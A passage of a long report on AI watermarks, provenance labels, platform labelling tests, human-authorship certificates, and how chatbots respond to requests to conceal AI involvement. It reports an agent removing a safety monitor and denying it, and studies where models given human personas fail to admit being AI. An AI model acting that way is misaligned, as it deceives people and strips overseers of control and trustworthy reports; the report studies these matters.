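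| Systems on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Apps using others' models under their own brand | 3 of 15 |

The numbers in the other three groups are low partly because marks get lost between companies. OpenAI and Stability AI marked pictures in their own products, but services that connected to their models didn't automatically pass the marks on. Many of the systems used open models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both companies build watermarks into some of their models with an open-source tool, but the researchers often couldn't find that watermark in those systems' pictures.

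The audit could also have missed marks. Meta, for instance, keeps its image watermark detector private, and a small app that used a watermark with a private detector, without documenting it, would have counted as unmarked. Two pictures per system are too few to estimate how often an inconsistent system marks its images.

Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on their pictures, but five of those let users avoid it. Rijsbosch and colleagues count the remaining four (8 per cent) as labelling deepfakes adequately. Only two companies with their own models used visible labels, although some refused to make the Trump picture at all.

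A newer audit covers the period since August 2026, when the Californian and European rules took effect. Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS checked whether 13 companies offer tools for detecting their own output. Seven had no dedicated public detector, which seems to break the law. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image its own generator had made.

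The audit's results can't be used to update the 38 per cent figure, because it tested detectors, and a company's detector may miss a picture either because the picture has no mark or because the detector is faulty. The cause makes no difference to the illustrator, since a client who uses the official checker gets no warning in either case.

### Marks for show

European law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but sets no minimum detection rate. A company could therefore add a fragile mark, announce that it complies and keep the customers who want to hide their use of AI. In the two-company example, both companies would mark their output, but if A's watermark survives editing and B's doesn't, customers worth 30 can still move to B, and B pays no fine.

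Nemecek and colleagues expect this behavior because announcing a watermark improves a company's reputation, while making it robust and open to outside testing brings costs and risks. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit, and warns that marking could become a "compliance ritual". After an audit of how platforms label AI content, David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, said that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously", Indicator reports.

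Shared tests would matter because a company can make the same watermark look good or bad by choosing the detection threshold. Nemecek and colleagues added noise to audio clips carrying Meta's AudioSeal watermark. At Meta's published threshold of 0.5, the detector missed four clips out of five. In a larger test, they lowered the threshold to 0.127, which allowed about 1 per cent false alarms, and the detector found the watermark in most noisy clips. The "99.9% effective" figure in OpenAI's old documents is similarly hard to interpret without the length of the text and the rate of false alarms.

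One proposal is to fix detection and false-alarm thresholds in advance. A mark for use in sensitive areas such as elections or education would have to remain detectable in at least 90 per cent of cases after ordinary edits, with at most 1 per cent false alarms. For critical uses, the figures would be 95 and 0.1 per cent. Accredited auditors would run the tests before release, at intervals afterwards and after any serious failure. Its proponents argue that a single test isn't enough, citing Volkswagen's diesel engines, which passed the standard laboratory test for years until independent researchers measured emissions on the road. Companies that failed or refused an audit could face fines or lose permission to operate in regulated sectors.

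This standard would be hard to meet for text. In OpenAI's own tests on psychology texts, with the false alarm rate set at 1 per cent, textGrain was detectable in about 80 per cent of passages of roughly 150 words and 95 per cent of passages twice as long. The detection rate for the shorter passages is below 90 per cent even before anyone edits them. Google's text watermark also fell well short in Nemecek and colleagues' tests after another program paraphrased or summarised the text. If regulators applied the standard to text now, they would have to reject the leading watermarks or lower the standard.

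The case is stronger for images, where the tested watermarks stayed above 90 per cent after ordinary edits. Rijsbosch and colleagues found metadata but no invisible watermark in 11 of the 19 systems with a mark. Metadata is easy to remove, but some of those companies may have chosen it because it is cheap and carries more information. Four of them also used a digital fingerprint, which can help recover lost metadata. A minimum standard would at least have required the others to add something more durable.

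Binding standards have drawbacks. Small developers would find audits expensive, so Nemecek and colleagues propose that public money fund the basic tests and that whoever puts a system to sensitive use pay for the full audit. Durable marks could also help governments trace individual writers, so the proposed basic certificate covers only marks that identify the company or model, not the user. Once some content is marked, readers may also trust unmarked content too much. But *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that without standards, providers have no clear way to comply, so a company that wants to mark its output properly might welcome them.

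### Hiding, cost and neglect

Expense, delay and loss of quality explain little of the reluctance to watermark text. InfoQ reports that Anthropic's watermark adds no delay and doesn't change the price. Aaronson says that a watermark needn't make the writing worse, because it only affects which of many equally good continuations the model picks. Companies do have to protect the secret keys and run a detector, which is a bigger burden for the maker of a small app than for Google.

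Some customers dislike watermarks for reasons unrelated to hiding their use of AI. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, attacked Anthropic's watermark as a perversion of writing and said that only his own needs should influence text generated for him. Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood how models choose words. Even if Aaronson is right, a company can lose customers who mistakenly believe that watermarks make the text worse.

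The visible labels in Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit are similarly ambiguous evidence of whether customers want to hide their use of AI. Three systems labelled pictures only in their free versions, so customers could pay to avoid the label, and two let users turn it off. That suggests demand for unlabelled pictures, but a logo in the corner also bothers people who would happily say they used AI. An invisible watermark doesn't spoil the picture, so paying to avoid one would be much clearer evidence of a wish to hide.

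Other customers want marks, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model may have legal duties of its own. OpenAI lets such customers turn on its text watermark for that reason. Segmind, which gives developers access to many companies' models, wrote in 2026 that adding provenance records to the models' output was a priority but "in progress, not shipped". It advised its customers to check which marks, if any, each model added. Marks can be missing because no company in the supply chain has taken responsibility for them, even if none is trying to please users who hide AI use.

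Legal liability may also push large companies towards marking. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that many of the companies that marked their images also run a social network, another media platform or a search engine. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social media companies can face liability for spreading harmful content, and marks help them find it. These companies also have more engineers and lawyers than a small app does, so we can't tell from the audit how much of the difference in marking comes from liability.

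The only direct evidence that fear of losing customers kept a company from marking its output is OpenAI's decision not to mark text, and even there nobody established how many of those customers wanted to hide their use of AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues write that providers often want to offer output without any sign of AI, but they measured only the marks and not the providers' motives. Eight of the ten big companies with their own image models marked their pictures, although fear of losing customers should have made them the least likely to do so, since they had the most customers to lose. In six of those eight, the researchers found metadata but no invisible watermark, and a customer who wants to hide the use of AI can usually remove metadata by taking a screenshot.

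## What happens to marks once content circulates

Once a picture leaves the generator, its marks depend on editing programs and platforms that usually belong to other companies. Those companies often have little to gain from preserving a mark and even less from showing it.

### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose the novelist generates a picture of a harbour with ChatGPT and does not want to hide the use of AI. The file starts out with a signed content credential, other metadata and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI adds these partly because European law requires marks.

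She then brightens the sky in an editing program, which may or may not preserve the credential. Preserving it takes extra work, and the software's maker benefits only if customers ask for it, as a news agency might. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that watermarks withstand more changes than credentials do, so the watermark will probably survive either way.

Next she posts the picture on social media. Platforms often delete metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy, but they can read it first. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helps lead C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Platforms have a commercial reason to do this, because knowing which posts are AI-made helps them decide what to recommend, while a visible label may reduce engagement.

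European law, by contrast, encourages the largest platforms to label deepfakes. The Digital Services Act requires them to reduce risks in areas such as elections and public security. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't require platforms to choose it.

Viewers can still miss a label. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. A suspicious viewer can download the picture and check it, but can find only the marks that the platform left in the file.

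### How often platforms show a label

The most recent test took place on 21 September 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files on four platforms from new accounts and checked for automatic labels a day later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent, although 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable marks.

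The novelist's harbour picture might have received a label, depending on where she posted it. In the test, Instagram and X labelled the ChatGPT picture, but TikTok didn't. All four platforms labelled everything made with Google's Gemini.

Indicator had run a similar test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Share labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
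|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |

In Indicator's first test, in autumn 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. Labelling has probably improved since then, and Instagram's rise is too large to be explained by chance results on a few files. But the tests used different tools, and the September figures come from at most 17 uploads per platform. In March, the result also depended on which device Indicator used to upload a file.

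Some failures in March occurred because AI generators stored their notices in different formats and platforms couldn't read them all. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta's generator put its AI notice in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs in content credentials, using different versions of the standard. Instagram apparently read the photo metadata but not the credentials, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's version. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, recommends that generators write the notice in both places.

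Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could still find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file. If a fan saves the harbour picture from X and posts it elsewhere, the file will probably reach the next platform with a watermark but no credential. That platform may fail to detect that AI was involved, because the detection methods that platforms publicly describe rely mainly on metadata and signals from their own tools.

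These tests show what happens when people leave the marks alone. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 ordinary posts from late August, most of which they found by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes among the posts from those searches, and only 14 of them had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

Labels were much more common on AI posts that the researchers found through keywords such as "madewithai". People who advertise their use of AI are presumably more willing to label it and less likely to remove a mark. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts that the researchers couldn't identify as AI-made.

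C2PA reports that TikTok alone has labelled more than three billion pieces of content, but nobody outside TikTok can say what share of its AI content that is.

### Who ends up with the marks

People who want to hide their use of AI can remove marks or choose one of the many generators in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found none. What a viewer can infer from a missing mark therefore depends on how many AI pictures lose their marks and whose pictures those are.

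This example assumes 100 pictures, half of them AI-made, with no marks on the human-made ones. If 90 per cent of the AI pictures keep their marks, viewers see 5 unmarked AI pictures and 50 unmarked human-made ones, so an unmarked picture has about a 9 per cent chance of being AI-made. If only 40 per cent keep their marks, 30 of the 80 unmarked pictures are AI-made, and the chance rises to about 38 per cent. At the 61 per cent labelling rate from the September test, it would be about 28 per cent.

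Now suppose that 30 of the AI pictures come from people who don't mind being found out and 20 from people who do. The relaxed group keeps 90 per cent of its marks and the worried group 10 per cent. Viewers then see 29 marked pictures, 27 of them from the relaxed group, which therefore bears most of the disclosure penalty. The other 21 AI pictures pass as human work, and 18 of them come from the worried group.

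The average is also a poor guide for anyone checking pictures where people have a reason to hide AI use. An illustration contest that bans AI will attract few AI users who don't mind being found out. If half of 100 entries are AI-made and only 10 per cent of those keep a mark, the organisers catch 5 entries, and the probability that an unmarked entry is AI-made falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. The detector could therefore be nearly useless to the organisers even if it is useful across a whole platform.

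### When some items have labels

Viewers may draw conclusions from a missing label without doing this arithmetic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts and asked whether the pictured events had happened. Six posts had real news photographs and six had AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels, a second saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the AI pictures, and a third saw "Misleading" on three of them.

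Either label lowered the perceived authenticity of the picture it was on by about 0.27 standard deviations, while pictures without a label gained 0.057. The gain was clear for real photographs, where it does no harm. For unlabelled AI pictures, it was about half as large and could have been due to chance; the study was too small to tell. There is thus some evidence that labels make other pictures look more authentic, but not yet good evidence that they do so for AI pictures that lack a label.

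*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged the claims in 24 news posts. The claims were either true or false, and each came with an AI-made or a human-made picture. Labelling the AI pictures helped participants slightly with false claims. They rejected 84.9 per cent of the false claims shown beside labelled AI pictures, compared with 82.1 per cent when the AI pictures had no label.

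However, participants who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims beside human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims beside AI pictures. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it only describes the picture's origin. They relied on the labels despite doubting them. Among participants who saw only correct labels, 67 per cent said they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures, though there were none.

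Both studies concern news, so they can't show whether a reader who sees AI labels on other books would assume the novelist's unlabelled illustrations were drawn by hand. An earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no effect on unlabelled ones, so the effect may also depend on the medium. If the effect does extend to art, each artist who accepts a label makes hiding AI use slightly more profitable for the others.

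One possible remedy is to label genuine items too. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a 2020 fact-checking experiment in which a "verified" label removed the extra trust that unlabelled headlines had gained.

### Signing at the camera

Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that for pictures and sound, devices should sign genuine recordings, and that marking AI output is the wrong approach. A camera's sensor turns light into electrical charges, which a converter turns into digital data. Kherraz would put a chip right after the converter to sign the data with a key stored on the device. Any later edit would then show up as a mismatch with the original.

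This reverses the incentive to remove the mark, because a photographer gains by keeping a signature that supports her claim, while someone who passes off a generated picture as her own drawing gains by removing an AI mark. A cheat would have to forge a signature, which is much harder than leaving out a mark. Kherraz adds that governments can regulate a limited number of camera makers more easily than every AI model. Blu-ray player makers already work under a comparable system of licences and device keys.

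Readers do seem to value such evidence. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants found news pictures more credible, and trusted the news source more, when they could see where the pictures came from. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that YouTube has begun to show "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when its credentials support this.

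Signing has to become very common before a missing signature is strong evidence that a picture is AI-made. Suppose half of all pictures are photographs and no AI picture has a camera signature. If photographers sign 20 per cent of their pictures, an unsigned picture has a 56 per cent chance of being AI-made, barely above the 50 per cent chance for any picture. If they sign 90 per cent, the chance rises to 91 per cent, and honest photographers whose pictures lack a signature come under heavy suspicion. Some of them will own an old camera or will have posted on a platform that deletes credentials.

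Almost every published photograph has also been edited. Kherraz accepts that viewers would need to compare the final version with the signed original, and hopes that browsers will make this easy. Few people are likely to make that comparison for a picture they look at for two seconds.

The scheme could endanger photographers too. If each camera has its own key, a government could gather all the pictures signed with that key and work out who took them. Many cameras could share a key, but then one stolen key would discredit the pictures from all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each camera a set of keys, with one picked at random, which makes tracing harder without making a theft as damaging as it would be with a single shared key.

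A signature also proves less than viewers may think. A camera will sign a staged scene just as it signs a real one, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) stresses that a valid signature can't establish that a scene is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the C2PA standard leaves some parts of a file unprotected, so software that checks the file may miss changes to those parts.

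None of this helps the novelist prove that she wrote her own prose. Kherraz concedes that text doesn't come from a sensor, so no device can verify that the novelist thought of a sentence herself. A signed photograph of her manuscript would prove only that the manuscript existed.

### Certifying human work

Writers' organisations have therefore turned to pledges. The US Authors Guild began certifying books as "Human Authored" in January 2025 and opened the scheme to non-members in 2026. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

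According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors prove their identity and sign a licence for each title, in which they promise that humans wrote the text. The Guild doesn't examine the text. Authors then receive a logo for the cover and a number that anyone can look up in a public database. Non-members pay $10 per title. The Guild limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, which should stop people who publish a generated book every day.

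The promise allows a tiny amount of AI-generated text, such as corrections from a grammar checker. It also allows an author to plan the whole book with a chatbot, as long as none of the chatbot's wording ends up in the book. For heavier editing, the Guild suggests asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author. Whether the novelist's polished chapters would pass that test depends on how much the chatbot rewrote.

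The certificate covers only the body text, so she could put "Human Authored" on the front of a book full of generated illustrations without breaking her promise. A reader who saw the logo next to a generated cover picture would probably think a person had made the picture too.

An author who falsely denies using AI can profit from the scheme if nobody finds out. Suppose the logo earns a self-published author an extra $500 over the life of a book. Honest and dishonest non-members pay the same $10, so the fee doesn't separate them. The dishonest author gains $490 after the fee. If only one such author in a hundred is caught, exposure would have to cost her more than $49,000 for lying to lose money on average.

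The Guild answers that exposure could be expensive. A false pledge breaks the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may count as consumer fraud. The author has also made the pledge under a verified name. An author who says nothing about AI runs none of these risks. The Guild also objects to the term "honor system", pointing out that publishers rely on authors' written promises of originality without checking them, and can sue if the promises are false.

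That comparison is imperfect because a false promise to a publisher often comes to light when somebody recognises copied passages and complains. Nobody can recognise generated prose as their own, so a false pledge about AI is less likely to produce a complainant with evidence. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, has said that a similar ban in a literary award isn't a real policy without detection tools. She raised the same concern with the Guild, as she recounts in *My concerns about the Authors Guild Human Authored certification*. Indie Author Magazine's *US UK author societies join forces to help identify human authored works* reports that she worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors who aren't entirely honest.

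The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable detector and may adopt one later. Yet in its own test, some detectors identified human writing without a mistake. Checking certified books with one of these would miss some AI text, but it would make a false pledge much riskier and put little burden on honest authors.

Other schemes investigate only when somebody complains. The founder of one seal told Writer Beware, in *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, "I cannot control if people lie", and said a complaint would lead to a request for proof of copyright. A registration certificate would be poor proof, because the US Copyright Office generally accepts what applicants tell it about AI.

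Some authors worry about books without the logo. One whom Friedman quotes asked whether shoppers would assume they were all written by AI. Only 5,000 titles are certified, so shoppers can infer almost nothing from a missing logo yet. If most human authors joined, a missing logo would strongly suggest AI use, and an author who had quietly used a chatbot would have to accept the suspicion or sign a false statement. Some would stop using AI, but others would lie about it.

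Certification of human writing is spreading anyway, and the Writers' Union of Canada launched its own certificate in late November 2026. In the blog post *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), one of the organisers complains that critics focus on absolute proof and compares the certificate to a union label. The certificate can express solidarity among writers without a detector, but it needs some way of catching false claims if it is to serve as evidence for buyers who will pay more for human writing.

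### Counting instead of catching

Susser and colleagues propose counting watermarks across a whole platform, which avoids judging individual works. A weak signal is enough for this because errors that would be unfair to one person can be corrected for in a count of a million items.

Suppose a music service scans a million songs with a detector that finds the watermark in 40 per cent of AI songs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If it flags 127,000 songs, then 300,000 of the million must be AI songs, producing 120,000 correct flags, while the 700,000 human songs produce 7,000 false ones. The service still can't tell who made any particular song, but it can compare genres, see whether AI songs take a growing share of royalties, and change its payment rules or recommendations.

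A scientific archive could use the same method. The preprint site arXiv stopped accepting unreviewed survey articles and position papers in computer science after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its moderators. It had to judge the growth of AI writing from rough impressions, and Susser and colleagues think watermarks could have let it measure that growth. They contrast this with arXiv's later decision to ban authors who cite invented references, which started an argument about individual guilt.

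If nobody faces punishment, they argue, no single creator will bother to evade the count. One musician's song makes no visible difference to the total, and she loses nothing if the service includes it. Employees might accept watermarks at work for the same reason, as long as managers learn only how much the whole company uses AI.

If a service can detect a watermark to count AI content, an editor or client with access to a detector can use the same watermark to expose one person. Google's public checker already lets anyone test a picture. The novelist who fears losing a contract therefore still has reason to avoid the watermark, whatever the platform promises. The proposal weakens her motive to evade it only if she feared the platform itself, or if nobody else can run the detector.

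Evasion also distorts estimates of how much content is AI-generated. In the music example, suppose half the detectable watermarks disappear, so the detector finds only 20 per cent of AI songs. It now flags 67,000 songs, and a service that still assumes a 40 per cent detection rate would estimate about 146,000 AI songs instead of 300,000. Susser and colleagues say that watermark detection is largely calibrated by design, because the same method determines how the mark is inserted and how software reads it. Their argument is persuasive for false alarms, but not for marks lost after the song leaves the generator. The service would have to check a random sample by other means, such as asking musicians for their project files.

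Susser and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Outsiders can't make the estimate without a representative sample of the platform's content, and a platform that profits from cheap AI music may not want to publish the result. Small providers and privately run models may add no watermark, though the authors expect a few large companies to account for most AI content. Anyone with the secret key could also add the watermark to other material and inflate the count.

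They also warn that a video watermark can hold enough data to identify the user's account, which would turn a counting tool into a surveillance tool. A text watermark can hold much less. A government that can cite a published percentage may feel that it has dealt with the problem, even though the figure doesn't show what anyone should do about it.

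## What AI systems do when asked to hide their own part in the work

A provider can watermark a chatbot's text whatever the user asks for. But if a user asks the model to help hide its part in the work, its response depends on whether the provider has trained it to comply, object or refuse. The novelist, for example, might ask a chatbot to write a scene in her style, and might also ask it to assure her publisher that she has never used one.

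### Six requests, from least to most deceptive

| Request | Whom it may mislead | About what | Who makes any false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in the user's voice | Readers who expect her own words | Who chose the words | Usually nobody |
| Make a draft sound less like AI | Readers, and anyone who runs a detector | Whether AI wrote the draft | Usually nobody |
| Leave the AI credit off a software contribution | The people who review the code | How the code was made | Nobody, unless the project's rules turn silence into a claim |
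| Fill in a form that asks about AI use | The journal, shop or office that asks | The answer to its question | The user, if she submits a wrong answer |
| Draft a false denial | Whoever receives it | Whether AI was involved | The user, in words the system wrote |
| Deny being an AI | The person talking to the system | What they are talking to | The system |

OpenAI treats the first request as routine. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who wants a livelier version of her introduction to a new group (OpenAI, 2025). The approved response begins "Hi everyone, I'm Fiona!" The model is writing as Fiona, but she will post the message herself, and her new colleagues probably don't care who polished it. The same help with a personal statement would mislead admissions staff at a university that uses these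 statements to judge how well applicants write.

The second request can be innocent, as when a writer only wants to cut clichés. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model has instructions never to use the word "delve". OpenAI assumes the model will obey, and discusses only whether it may reveal the instruction. A user who asks for rewrites until a detector passes the text clearly wants to evade the detector, but the chatbot may make much the same edits for her as for the writer cutting clichés. If the chatbot watermarks its text, its own rewriting won't remove the watermark, because the model adds a new one as it picks the new words. She would have to rewrite the text by hand or with another tool.

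Even an honest user may need help with a form. The correct answer to Amazon's question about AI depends on who wrote the first draft, and a chatbot that wrote it earlier in the same conversation can tell her so. If she has the chatbot enter the wrong answer, she makes the false statement when she submits the form. An AI agent that operates her browser and submits the form itself plays a larger part in the lie, though the account and the declaration are still hers.

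A chatbot often can't tell whether a denial of AI use is true. An author who wrote every word herself, but whose readers accuse her of using AI, may reasonably want help with a letter to her publisher, and a lying author would ask for the same letter. The chatbot can tell which author is asking only if the conversation or its memory contains the drafts, for example because it wrote the chapters earlier in the same conversation.

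The last request differs from the others because the system itself would make the false statement. Suppose the novelist lets an AI agent answer her email, and an editor asks whether a person is replying. If the agent claims to be a human assistant, it deceives someone who never agreed to a pretence. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

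### OpenAI's rules for GPT

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the document now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains that each rule has a level that determines who can change it. No instruction in a conversation can override a root-level rule. OpenAI sets the system-level rules, and developers who build products on the models can change developer-level ones. Users can switch off a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, and a clear hint from the context is enough to override a guideline.

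In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule. It protected both users and third parties, and it covered untrue statements and the deliberate withholding of facts that would materially change someone's understanding. Only an explicit instruction could override it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with its predecessor and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

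If the novelist asks GPT for a letter telling her publisher about the new chapters and doesn't mention AI, a user-level rule against lying would prohibit GPT from adding that she wrote them unaided. The rule would no longer apply if she explicitly told GPT to say so. Under OpenAI's 2025 edition, the model should follow developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", though the edition adds that using its output to mislead others may violate the company's usage policies. OpenAI can act against an account that breaks those policies, but it is unlikely to learn that the novelist's letter was false.

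OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains this restraint by arguing that models shouldn't judge instructions by the company's own view of what is good for society. A model that did so would apply one company's opinions about ghostwriting or AI in novels to everyone who uses it.

Some of the new guidance favors disclosure. Under the value of care, OpenAI wants GPT to consider people who use or rely on its work and to follow the social and professional norms of the setting, according to 日本時事新聞. A journal's rule on disclosing AI is surely such a norm, so GPT might reasonably mention it to a scientist who asks for help with a submission. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the guidance on norms as a default, and a scientist who wants to hide her use of AI has a reason to change it.

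OpenAI also requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social convention accepts. It has moved this rule from root level to user level. The rule works well when a user doesn't realise what an agent is about to do, such as email two hundred strangers. It protects the novelist's publisher less, because the person who gives permission gains from the lie.

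Under the new text, GPT can do more than comply or refuse. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. GPT can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually want as a decision she has already made. It could handle a request for a false denial of AI use the same way, by pointing out that getting caught usually does more harm than admitting it, and then letting the user choose. 日本時事新聞 also quotes a warning against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture, which limits how often GPT should do this.

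Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Requests to hide AI use are difficult because being faithful to the user would lead to one answer and being honest with her reader to another. OpenAI also concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the revision that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

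### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In the January 2026 edition of *Claude's Constitution*, the company hopes that Claude will usually understand a situation well enough to construct any rule Anthropic might have given it. For the last request, though, it sets a rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The word "sincerely" leaves room for role-play, since someone who asks Claude to play a Victorian detective and then asks the detective whether he is human already knows the answer.

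The rule mentions users, and the editor who receives an agent's email isn't one. But Claude is also expected more generally to be honest and considerate with people whose instructions it doesn't take, such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude may therefore argue for the novelist's interests, but it shouldn't tell the editor that a human wrote the email.

In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's distinction between sincere assertions and performative ones, such as playing a character or arguing the devil's case. The honesty standard applies to sincere assertions, and neither a scene in the novelist's voice nor a letter she will sign is a sincere assertion by Claude. For most requests in the table, then, Claude's own honesty doesn't settle whether it should help, and it has to weigh the harm its help might do. Anthropic wants it to consider how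 likely and serious the harm is, how much its help adds to what the user could do anyway, and what kinds of people would plausibly send the same message.

Those considerations clearly favour helping with Fiona's greeting, and helping most people who want a draft to sound less mechanical. They don't settle whether Claude should help with the letter to the publisher. The lie could lead to the publisher having to withdraw the book, but the novelist could write the letter herself in five minutes. Two careful readers of the constitution could disagree about this case, and Claude could presumably help in one conversation and decline in another.

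OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether a chatbot may give a false answer to hide which model it runs on. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives the example of Fred, a chatbot built on GPT-4 whose developer doesn't want customers to know this. When a customer asks, the approved answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The claim not to be sure is untrue, but OpenAI approves it because the developer gave an explicit instruction. Anthropic would also let a developer keep the underlying model confidential, but Claude should decline to answer rather than give a false answer. Fred does admit to being a bot, so the example doesn't show that OpenAI would let a developer pass GPT off as human.

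### Whether models admit to being AI

Researchers have begun to test whether models behave as developers' rules intend. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports 19,200 responses from 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers gave the models human professional identities, such as a neurosurgeon with years of experience, and asked about their knowledge and expertise. They counted how often a response acknowledged that it came from an AI, and compared that rate with the rate under neutral instructions.

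Models that readily acknowledged being AI under neutral instructions did so much less often when given a professional role, and the rate varied widely by role. In response to the first question, models playing a financial adviser acknowledged being AI 30.8 per cent of the time, and those playing a neurosurgeon only 3.5 per cent. In a further experiment, explicit permission to reveal that they were AI raised the rate from 23.7 to 65.8 per cent. The models could evidently describe themselves correctly, but mostly stayed in the role unless the instructions let them step out of it.

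This experiment doesn't measure lying quite as Anthropic's rule defines it. A response that credits a surgeon's skill to medical school without mentioning AI is misleading, but the model may not have been asked whether the surgeon was a machine. That distinction matters little to a patient who takes the advice. The instructions also described a human career, so the models couldn't be candid without breaking an instruction. Proprietary systems such as ChatGPT and Claude may behave differently, and so may newer models.

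*Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports a more direct test, which used four levels of instructions. A mild version told the model that it was a 20-year-old woman called Jane. The harshest also told it never to say it was an AI. For most levels, the researchers also tried adding a 200-word description of Jane's personality and way of talking, to see whether a richer character would make the model less forthcoming. They counted anything short of an explicit admission, including a coy or ambiguous reply, as a failure to disclose, which is sensible if the aim is to protect someone who needs to know.

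*RealityTest* (2026) reports in its summary that instructions to hide the AI's identity suppressed disclosure, and describes the study as the first to test this in speech. A company that wants its phone agent to pass as human may therefore need only one sentence in the agent's instructions. A disclosure rule that is this easy to cancel protects people from being misled by accident, but hardly from a developer who means to deceive them.

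*RealityTest* addresses that experiment's reliance on a small set of artificial questions in English. Its questions come from people who wrote or spoke them in five languages. Earlier researchers had collected over 2,500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?", but for systems that predate today's language models. Variety matters because a suspicious caller may ask indirectly, for example about the weather where Jane is sitting, and a model that answers a direct question truthfully might still make up an answer to that one.

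The issue is more pressing in speech. *RealityTest* cites an experiment in which listeners identified AI voices correctly only 60 per cent of the time, not far above guessing. A caller can't run a watermark detector while she talks, so often she can only check by asking whether she is talking to an AI.

None of these experiments covers milder requests, such as the novelist asking for a letter that denies she used AI. A model could always admit to being an AI when asked and still write that letter.

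### Credit lines on code

The third request comes up every day in software development. Developers save changes to a program in batches called commits, each with a short message describing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default ends the message with a line naming Claude as co-author. A developer can turn this off in the settings or edit the message before sharing the code.

A credit line is therefore about as easy to lose as a picture's metadata, and it shows as little about how much the AI did, since the same line appears whether the agent wrote an entire module or renamed one variable. Developers may want to remove it for reasons other than hiding AI use. The line advertises a product, and the word "co-author" suggests a kind of authorship that copyright law doesn't recognise in a machine. A developer who wrote the code herself and used the agent only to save it might fairly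 call the credit wrong.

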